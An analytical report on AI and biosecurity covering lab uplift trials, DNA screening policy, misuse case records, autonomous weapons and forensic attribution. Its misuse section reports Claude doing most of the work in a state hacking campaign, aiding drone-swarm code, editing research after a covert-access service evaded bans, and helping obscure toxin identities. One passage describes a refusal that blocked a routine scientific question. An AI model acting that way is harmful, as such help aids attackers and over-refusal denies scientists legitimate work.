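How far the trial applies to newer models depends on why so many people failed. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that biologists learn their trade like plumbers or surgeons, by repeating delicate movements beside someone who has mastered them. If she is right, a better chatbot will not help a beginner much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also says that the main barrier for an untrained person is more often skill than knowledge.

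Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues write that inexperience is a weak defence because some kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results partly support both sides. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect of a craft that people learn by watching. But more than half of the internet group kept cells growing, which the researchers had expected to require a mentor.

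The best evidence comes from the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis of these conversations by SecureBio and RAND. The analysis focused on a planning step that a person could complete entirely on a computer before any lab work. The original paper had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 12 of them, about one in five, finished the task, so the problem seemed to be their manual skill.

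The laboratory notebooks, however, show that many of the 56 had ordered the correct materials along with several wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve of 29 is 41%, roughly double the earlier rate. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, had similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

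Sixty people in the AI group ordered materials. If good advice had given all of them a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate as those who already had one, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since those who spotted the right plan despite poor advice may also have been more capable. Still, it suggests that lack of hands-on skill accounted for less of the failure than the headline result implied.

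Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. But their evidence is about the quality of advice, and the trial showed how much can go wrong between receiving advice and acting on it.

### What developers report about stronger models

Researchers struggle to run trials fast enough to keep up with the technology. This one took four people more than a year to set up, and METR counted four new leading models during the weeks it was running. By early October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial of that year's models, and the available evidence about them came from written tests and from their developers.

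AI's measured effect is much larger on written tests than in the laboratory. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 hard questions about why experiments go wrong. According to Hindustan Times, leading human experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with AI scored 28%, and the newest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices' score comes from a study by the research division of Scale AI, an American company. *Novice Uplift?*, an essay critical of that study, notes that AI raised novices' accuracy across the study's biology questions from 5% to 17%. That is still a poor mark, as the essay says, but it is more than three times their score without AI, while the laboratory estimate was 1.4 times.

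The novices also did much worse than the models they were consulting. A beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. This gap gives some protection against untrained attackers, but perhaps only temporarily, because it is smaller with models that need less guidance.

Developers set thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. Showing that models actually give such help would require much stronger evidence. The companies acted without waiting for that evidence because an attack could come first.

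Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, the company treated the lower threshold as reached but judged that the higher one was not. It added that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company was assessing its own product, and outsiders cannot fully check its judgement.

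Help with known weapons, the lower threshold, raises s and lowers C for a small group that has some training but no weapons programme to learn from. It matters less to a government that already employs specialists. Help with new weapons, the higher threshold, matters more to a government, because an agent that spared its own population would raise B. Anthropic's finding on the higher threshold is therefore somewhat reassuring about states, but its finding on the lower one is a reason to worry about small groups.

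Amazon reached a milder conclusion about an unnamed model that it tested before release. Gupta and colleagues had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using a search engine and some using the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool each writer had used. The team counted uplift as "material" only if AI improved a score by at least a tenth of its range and by more than chance would explain. The improvement had to meet both conditions among people who planned with AI from the start and among people who used it to revise an earlier plan. No biological score met that standard, but a smaller improvement would not have counted. The grades are also educated guesses, because nobody carried out any of the plans.

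The lowest of the specialists' average estimates was that an AI-assisted biological plan had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Using that figure and the earlier cost of 5 in the inequality, someone who values success at 100 expects to gain 2.6, which is less than the cost, so he has no reason to try even without a penalty. Someone who values success at 10,000 expects to gain 260. With a 15% chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed 1,700 to stop him, more than ten times what the criminal in the earlier example had to lose. Protection against such a novice therefore comes almost entirely from his low chance of success, so even a modest increase in that chance matters.

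### Trained groups and automated laboratories

No published trial has measured how much AI helps a team of trained biologists. METR considers such trials essential but much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI systems on the records of 20 real projects in ordinary drug and genetics research, each cut off where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The two best systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. A different choice may sometimes have been just as good, so the score could be too low. The systems interpreted earlier results well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Only a trained user could supply such hints. If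 the same is true of weapons work, AI may most help people who already have some expertise, and a trial of beginners would not measure that benefit.

Machines are also taking over some of the manual laboratory work. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and, over six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. It also reports that scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design 16 working viruses, all of which infect only bacteria. Both projects had experienced staff and a good laboratory, and the automated laboratory still needed people to keep it running. The results are evidence that AI can lower C for a capable organisation, but little evidence of whether it can do so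 for someone working in a garage.

AI may help a state more by reducing the number of people a biological weapons programme needs than by reducing its cost. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, any of whom might have defected, as Pasechnik did. If AI let a government do similar work with a few dozen, the programme would be cheaper and harder to discover, which would lower d. Nobody has tested whether AI could do this, and growing, storing and delivering an agent would still take equipment and staff.

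### Safeguards inside the models

Developers can restore some of the difficulty by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters around it. In Amazon's study, for example, the model provided material uplift for radiological attacks, so the company retrained it and updated the filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds.

Such safeguards cover only the models that have them. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher put a routine question about clinical samples to several systems. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and the expert who wrote the question gave the best of them higher marks than an older Claude model. This was one question with one judge, but it shows that refusals can obstruct legitimate scientists while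 leaving C unchanged for anyone willing to use another model.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Whatever model an attacker uses, a design can do no harm until someone makes it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can check orders before filling them. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this screening to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus. Companies had screening software within a few years.

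In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains how companies like his, which makes synthetic DNA, screen orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. This costs money and delays some shipments. While screening is voluntary, a company that skips it can win customers from one that doesn't, so Gammack wants the government to require it.

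Comparing orders with known threats works less well if AI can redesign a protein so that it looks unfamiliar but does the same thing. In a study published in Science in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign proteins of concern and ran the results through screening software, which missed some of them. The team worked only on computers and did not show that any of the designs would have been dangerous.

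The team told the software's makers before the public, and they wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. On average, the improved programs caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. That is a good result, but the test covered one generation of design tools. Hindustan Times says screening needs regular updates like other software, and asks who will pay for them and who will check that suppliers install them.

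The American government told DNA suppliers to start screening for dangerous functions as well as known sequences by 13 October 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported less than two weeks before the deadline that the promised guidance on how to do so had not appeared.

### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main provisions. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep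 records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The 2026 US policy on synthetic DNA adds independent testing and penalties to an existing screening requirement. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* shows that an earlier policy had already made screening a condition of federal research money. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of Science's report on the 2026 policy, is therefore not quite right to say that this policy made voluntary screening compulsory. Suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the earlier policy, but NIST will now test them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution,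 which gives universities a reason to police their own staff.

These penalties fit the deterrence model well. A university has a lot to lose and is easy to find, and the government can withhold a grant without a court or an army. But the penalties fall on legitimate laboratories, to make them buy from careful suppliers. They don't threaten the attacker, who probably has no federal grant.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by 王, hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers anyway. Some may find it simpler to use one procedure for everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires this and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST may not get the money its work depends on. NTI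 wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market, and bills before both chambers would do much of that. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA companies, have signed a letter calling for a law.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work and also supported the novice trial, set targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose an attacker picks a supplier at random and a refusal ends his attempt. If both targets were met, the supplier would have about a 72% chance of refusing him. In the third row of the earlier table, s would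 fall from 0.8 to about 0.22, and the required penalty from 500 to 116.

Screening can also make punishment more likely, because a flagged order comes with a customer's name and reaches the authorities before anyone is hurt. Few other measures improve both denial and attribution. If every flagged order led investigators to the right person, the overall chance of punishment in this example would rise from 15% to about 40%, and the required penalty would drop to 43.

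All this assumes that the attacker doesn't know which suppliers are careless. If he did, s would go back to 0.8 and the required penalty to 500. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that make it hard to tell where an order would get through. Publishing each supplier's test results would reward the careful suppliers but also show attackers which ones are careless.

An attacker could also buy synthetic DNA abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to similar screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that access to the American market could spread screening further without a treaty. Foreign suppliers that wanted American customers would have to meet American standards. The ozone treaty used trade in a similar way, and synthetic DNA, like CFCs, is a product that governments can stop at a border.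 This pressure is weaker on suppliers that sell only in their own countries.

Screening probably does most to stop novices, who depend on commercial suppliers and have few alternatives if refused. A trained group has more options, so a refusal may delay it and expose it to investigators without ending the attempt. A government can make its own DNA, so screening by private companies will hardly affect it.

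Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, supports screening but calls it only one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural outbreaks. If these measures cut the attacker's benefit in the table's third row from 100 to 50, the penalty needed to deter him would fall from 500 to 233. Defenders would not need to know in advance whether the attacker was a loner or a government.

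## What records of misuse and autonomous attacks show

A ban on malicious uses, unlike a vaccine, works only if somebody notices who is breaking it. The companies that run AI models are often well placed to notice, because users type their plans into the companies' own systems. Some companies now publish cases of misuse. These cases show what people actually attempt better than experiments do, but they include only misuse that a company detected and chose to disclose. If a company detects ten weapons projects, its customers could have started 20 if it catches half of them, or 1,000 if it catches one in a hundred.

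### Five biology cases

The fullest account of possible biological misuse is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes five cases in which scientists hid that they were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its model, Claude. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and most of the biological details.

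In May 2026 an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it would spread more easily and escape immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. They closed the accounts and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The service's operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the chikungunya research.

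The same month, Anthropic found a researcher who was planning experiments to adapt a highly lethal bird flu to mammals. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the data suggested that the researcher's group had samples of the virus. Filters blocked the work on the stronger models, so the researcher could use only two of the weakest, which Anthropic judged had given mostly clerical help.

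A third user had Claude Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins in state-backed programmes, largely for medical purposes. One of them asked Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The filter let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from copying known weapons.

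An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, describes all five cases as attempts to enhance pathogens or toxins. That description fits the first two, but the other three had plausible medical or defensive aims, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Under the general-purpose criterion, all five scientists could say that their purpose was peaceful, and this would be hard to disprove from their conversations with Claude. They may not even have known the real purpose of their work. As Anthropic points out, most researchers in the Soviet programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

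Anthropic could close the accounts in the two toxin cases without deciding whether the scientists had a hostile purpose. It closed them for breaking its rule on where customers may be located, and such a violation is much easier to prove. A court enforcing a ban on uses would need to know what the scientists meant to do with their results. Anthropic's description of the cases also does not establish how much of the planned laboratory work took place or whether any army had plans for it.

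In a wider search, the company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Hacking by states and criminals

Intent is easier to establish in hacking, because breaking into a ministry and copying its files has few innocent explanations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of misuse linked to a state. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The company confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of the organisations.

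People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. When the group took data from a victim's database, for example, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. If the 80–90% estimate measured labour, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so people had to check what it found.

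Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closed accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and some of the affected organisations. This ended the group's known use of Claude, but losing an account is a trivial penalty for a government.

Most of this relies on Anthropic's own account. In its report, Anthropic names no victims and gives no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records. It also urges security teams to adopt AI, which it sells.

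A Russian case in Anthropic's 2026 report has more outside support. Anthropic describes a group that targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine's government or drone industry, and says its findings match public reporting on the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had published an account of one of the group's methods in July 2026.

The same report describes criminals who stole data and demanded payment, and a politically motivated hacker. Anthropic says each ran campaigns against several victims, and that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is the clearest real-world evidence that AI lowers C, the cost of an attempt, for groups and individuals as well as states. It is weaker evidence about biological attacks, because a hacker needs no laboratory and can try again the same day.

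### How a provider enforces its rules

A provider can first check its customers. It may refuse people in certain countries or ask for proof of identity. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that by April Anthropic had begun asking some users for government-issued documents. Once a customer has access, automated filters look for dangerous requests and answers, blocking some exchanges and flagging others for investigators.

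The investigators look at the whole account, because a request that seems harmless may be part of a larger plan. They can also consider things a filter would miss, such as the military institute in the chikungunya application. If they find a violation, the company can warn the user, close the account or refer the case to the authorities. It can also alert other AI companies, since someone who loses access to one model can try another.

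Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total gives little idea of how many people sought weapons, because it covers every kind of violation, including use by people under 18, and one person or company can hold thousands of accounts. The rise could reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

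Closing accounts on this scale also affects innocent people. About 398,000 users appealed in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed its decision for 42,000 of them, or 11%. Anthropic reports that only about 3% of appeals succeeded in the previous half-year. Under a treaty with severe penalties, the same kind of error could put someone in prison.

Closing an account is a weak punishment. In the deterrence inequality, suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the violator and opening a new account costs him 1. Even if the company caught him every time, he would lose only 1 per account. Account closures work mainly as denial, by interrupting the project and making it more expensive. The violator faces a serious penalty only if the company refers him to the authorities and they can reach him, which is unlikely when he works for another government.

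Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that filters alone cannot distinguish harmful work from beneficial work. It now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for users it has vetted as legitimate. This would be a problem for supporters of a ban on uses, similar to the one they face over withholding chips, because a provider that cannot see a user's purpose has to control access rather than use.

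### Why individuals and states need different defences

In August 2026, RAND (2026) published a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks that combines nine measures, arguing that no single safeguard is enough. The table groups the measures by aim and shows which terms of the inequality each group would mainly affect.

| Aim | Measures | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive ones | Lowers s, raises C |
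| Restrict materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Lowers s, raises C |
| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | Raises d |
| Deter attacks | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid response to outbreaks | Raises d and a, lowers B |

RAND treats individuals and states differently because individuals depend more on outside information and materials. A lone attacker with little money or training may have to give up if he can't get them. States have their own experts and laboratories. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises the RAND strategy, says that states may be "immune to access controls" and that deterring them means convincing them an attack would gain them less and harm them more. RAND places well-funded groups with states, which seems right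 because such groups can also get round restrictions, but they have no territory or exports to threaten.

None of the nine measures is itself a penalty. Early warning and attribution would make it easier to find a guilty state, but other governments would still have to punish it. The Soviet case shows that good information achieves little when they don't. Rapid response to outbreaks lowers the attacker's benefit whether or not other governments are willing to punish the attack. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that RAND presents this kind of preparation as a form of deterrence.

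The strategy depends heavily on companies and governments pooling their warnings. An attacker might question several AI models and buy materials from several suppliers, so each company would see only one ambiguous sign. Suppose one customer in a million is planning an attack, and each warning sign is ten times as common among attackers as among other customers. A customer who shows one sign has about a one in 100,000 chance of being an attacker. With five independent signs, the chance rises to about one in 11, which is high enough to justify an investigation.

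In practice the signs would not be independent. A vaccine researcher might show all five by asking several models about the same virus and ordering DNA, cells and enzymes to study it. Pooled warnings would therefore work best if investigators could also check who employed the customer and what the work was for. Sharing the warnings would require companies to give competitors and governments information about mostly innocent people.

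RAND warns that several of the measures will be ineffective if the United States acts alone, and that some will take years to build. This is a reason to want a global protocol even if its penalties deter nobody, because it could require every country to screen orders and exchange warnings.

### Models that nobody monitors

Most of these defences depend on somebody running the model for the user. When users run an open-weight model themselves, the developer has no account to close and no record of what they ask.

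In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, says her team tested several open-weight models and found their abilities "quite comparable" to those of the most advanced ones. The open-weight models' safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack, and that closed models are not tamper-proof either. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that users cannot remove, but she isn't sure they will ever succeed.

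Other estimates measure how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones. At the end of 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average delay at about three months, and the British government's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months. Graylin's estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models is similar, though only some of the Chinese models are open.

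Suppose that in January a closed model first became able to guide a trained group through a difficult step. If these delays applied, an open model could do the same between April and September. Monitoring the closed model would protect people for a few months, which might be enough time to update DNA screening software but not to negotiate a treaty. The estimates are for general ability, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter.

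Copying may keep the delay short. Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. It says such exchanges helped train Alibaba's Qwen models. This is an accusation against a competitor, and it does not show how much Qwen gained. But Anthropic's safeguards would not carry over to a copy, and many Qwen models are open.

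Users can also combine monitored and unmonitored models. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to design a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system ran on local models, so closing his account stopped the design work but not the system. A ban on malicious uses would still make such conduct illegal, but Mali's government, which would have to enforce the ban, was the customer.

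The War on the Rocks essay, written by someone who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that specialised programs for designing proteins and genomes matter more for biology than chatbots do, and that their developers built them with a fraction of the resources of a leading chatbot. It describes DNA synthesis as the clearest point to intervene, since DNA is the only thing a virus-maker would need to buy that points to a particular type of virus. According to Axios, Guerra is also concerned about openly available biological tools and data. She suggests letting only legitimate scientists use the most dangerous datasets, though this could slow research.

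### Weapons that choose their own targets

An armed drone that carries its own software has no provider to monitor it either. Anthropic reports one attempt to use Claude to build such a weapon. From mid-May 2026, a team, probably a small freelance one in Russia, wrote software for a swarm of explosive drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team trained its image recognition on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic closed the team's accounts and reported no use in battle. The case is good evidence that some developers want a weapon that would break the specimen clause on autonomous attacks.

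Weapons that select equipment to attack have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, from the 1990s, flies over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The current dispute is about weapons that select people, or vehicles with people inside, without a human decision.

The most famous case is from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of the internationally recognised government had used drones against retreating fighters the year before. The panel mentioned the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, and said that such weapons could attack without a data link to their operator. But it listed the Kargu-2 alongside remotely piloted aircraft and other munitions, and did not say which of them had hit anyone or whether a Kargu-2 had been in autonomous mode. Some news reports still presented this as the first time a drone had hunted people by itself.

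The Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous functions. After the report, its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Neither statement is conclusive, because a manufacturer has an interest in emphasising autonomy to buyers and playing it down after an accusation. The evidence from Libya shows that a weapon advertised as autonomous was on a battlefield, but not that anyone used it autonomously.

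The evidence from Ukraine is much better for a more limited kind of autonomy, in which an operator picks the target and software guides the drone for the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of attacks that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%, because jamming no longer stopped the drone. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army that gave up the software would need about seven drones for each hit instead of one or two, so it would have a reason to break a ban. But Bondar found that people were still choosing the targets, so a ban on weapons that select their own targets would not necessarily cover this software.

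Claims that software has chosen a target come mostly from interested parties. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks. No independent investigator confirmed which attacks these were or what the drones hit. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. An agency that has captured such a drone can examine its computer and software, so the statement is reasonable evidence of what the V2U can do. It is weaker evidence of what happened in any particular strike, and the agency is an interested party because it was describing an enemy's weapon.

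In 2024, the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The report cited six Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked each target independently. By the officers' account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved every target. A ban that prohibited only attacks without human approval would permit such a system, however little time the person spent on each decision.

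## Whether the culprit can be identified

Nobody disputed whose army was bombing Gaza, so the argument over Lavender was about how officers chose their targets. After an epidemic or a suspected cyberattack, investigators may first have to work out whether there was an attack. Bidwell and Bhatt, in *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats*, described deterrence through attribution as the US government's main policy tool against biological weapons. According to CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, most experts expect an attacker to use a biological weapon secretly, so a government that wants to deter attackers has to notice an attack and trace it quickly.

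### Four things to establish

Investigators have to find out whether there was an attack, who carried it out and who ordered it. To enforce a ban on uses of AI, they must also show that AI contributed.

It can be hard to tell even that an attack has happened. In 1984, 751 people in a small city in Oregon fell ill with salmonella, and health officials at first blamed restaurant workers. A year later the leader of a nearby religious commune accused some of his followers of contaminating salad bars, and investigators found the same strain in the commune's laboratory.

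Finding the person who released a germ doesn't show whether anyone ordered the release. A government scientist may have followed orders, or he may have stolen the germ from the government. Sanctions on his country would make sense if he followed orders, but if he stole the germ, they would punish the victim of the theft.

The specimen clause on biological weapons would require a prosecutor to prove that the accused used an AI system, and perhaps that it made a substantial difference. An ordinary weapons ban doesn't require this proof, because it applies whatever tools the maker used. If investigators could prove AI's role for only half the attackers they identified, the penalty needed in the third row of the earlier table would double to 1,000.

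Drafters could avoid the problem by leaving completed attacks to the existing ban and applying the new rule only at the design stage, when the main evidence is on the suspect's computer.

### The anthrax letters

The best-documented investigation of a biological attack began in October 2001, after someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. Threatening notes came with the powder, so it was clearly an attack. The FBI spent 600,000 hours and conducted more than 10,000 interviews to find the sender, with inquiries on six continents.

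Scientists soon identified the spores as the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland had received the strain, and laboratories around the world later acquired it, so investigators could not identify the source from the strain alone.

When scientists grew the spores on plates, a few colonies looked different from the rest and carried distinctive mutations. The FBI commissioned tests for four of the mutations and collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories. Eight samples contained all four mutations, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask at Fort Detrick, labelled RMR-1029.

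Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, was responsible for the flask. He died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

The FBI had asked for an independent review of its science, which the National Research Council published as *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). The committee agreed that the spores were the Ames strain and had not been genetically engineered. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores having come from the flask but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. Laboratories had also received imprecise instructions for preparing their samples, which weakened the comparisons.

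The mailed spores could not have come directly from the flask, because someone would have had to grow new spores from its contents. The committee concluded that the scientific data provided leads but "did not rule out other sources". It took no position on Ivins's guilt because it had not reviewed the police work or any classified evidence. David Relman, its vice chair, said in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) that newer methods of reading DNA could have strengthened or weakened the link to the flask.

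Conditions favoured the investigation, because the FBI could search American laboratories and compel witnesses, and the attacker had used a strain that scientists knew well. The FBI still took almost seven years to settle on a suspect. During that time, the attorney general publicly called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". The government cleared Hatfill in 2008, after agreeing to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

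The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how long the spores took to prepare or how much skill the work needed. If investigators could not judge the maker's skill from the spores, they would be unlikely to learn from similar evidence whether a chatbot had helped an attacker.

### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

An engineered organism offers more clues than a natural strain, because its designer has to make many small choices about its DNA. Scientists in the same laboratory tend to make similar choices. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) reports a competition that tested how well software could recognise a laboratory by these choices.

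The competition ran from July to November 2020 and used 81,833 plasmids, small pieces of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Scientists from 3,751 laboratories had deposited them with Addgene, a non-profit repository. The organisers grouped all laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into one category, which left 1,314 possible answers. The 299 teams trained their software on plasmids with known origins, then had to identify which laboratories other plasmids came from.

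The winning team's first guess was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 70–76% for the best earlier methods. A random guess would have been right less than 0.1% of the time. The correct answer was among the winner's top ten guesses in 94.9% of cases.

Investigators may find a longer list of answers more useful, because they can probably rule out anyone not on it. The winner's top 11 answers included the right one 95% of the time. Reaching 99% required 299 answers, or 177 when the organisers combined the winning entries. Such a list would save investigators a great deal of work, but would not by itself justify sanctions.

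Many of the programs also gave misleading estimates of their own reliability. Answers given with 90% confidence should be right nine times out of ten. For three of the four prizewinning teams, the stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 23.5 percentage points. The organisers had not rewarded accurate estimates of confidence, and the fourth team did much better, so the problem looks fixable. Until it is fixed, a minister in a crisis would probably struggle to judge how far to trust the software's answer.

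The competition was also much easier than a real investigation, as Crook and colleagues acknowledge. Every sample was engineered and reasonably complete, and its maker had not tried to hide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) adds that laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens are missing from public repositories such as Addgene. A secret weapons laboratory would be missing from any collection. Software that can choose only among known laboratories cannot identify a secret one, and may name an innocent one instead.

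The Bulletin article suggests identifying the laboratory's country or region, since a secret laboratory probably shares some habits with registered ones nearby. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified which of 33 countries a plasmid came from, with more than 75% accuracy. Knowing the country is closer to what an international ban needs, because sanctions fall on countries. But a scientist who moves abroad may keep his habits, so they may not show which government he works for.

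Governments would also want to know how the software reached its answer, because a match to a laboratory might rest on DNA that looked distinctive but was really a common contaminant. PlasmidHawk, a system from Rice University, shows which DNA fragments led to each match and is nearly as accurate as the best alternative. The Bulletin article warns that some engineering leaves no detectable trace and that a skilled attacker might plant a false one. It recommends that investigators combine genetic evidence with intelligence and the pattern of the outbreak.

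### Recognising AI's contribution

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for tools that can distinguish natural DNA sequences from those that AI has generated or improved. The commission, an American advisory group now based at the Atlantic Council, also wants sequence-design programs to mark their output so that investigators can trace it. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the company Radical Numerics says its model can already identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens.

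Such tools would work best against someone who used AI to write the DNA. They would not detect a chatbot's help in explaining a failed experiment or planning the work, because advice leaves no mark on the DNA. An attacker who grew a natural strain, like the anthrax in the letters, could have used AI throughout without leaving any sign of it in the germ. Marking an AI program's output works only if the developer adds the feature and users cannot remove it, which is hard to ensure with open software.

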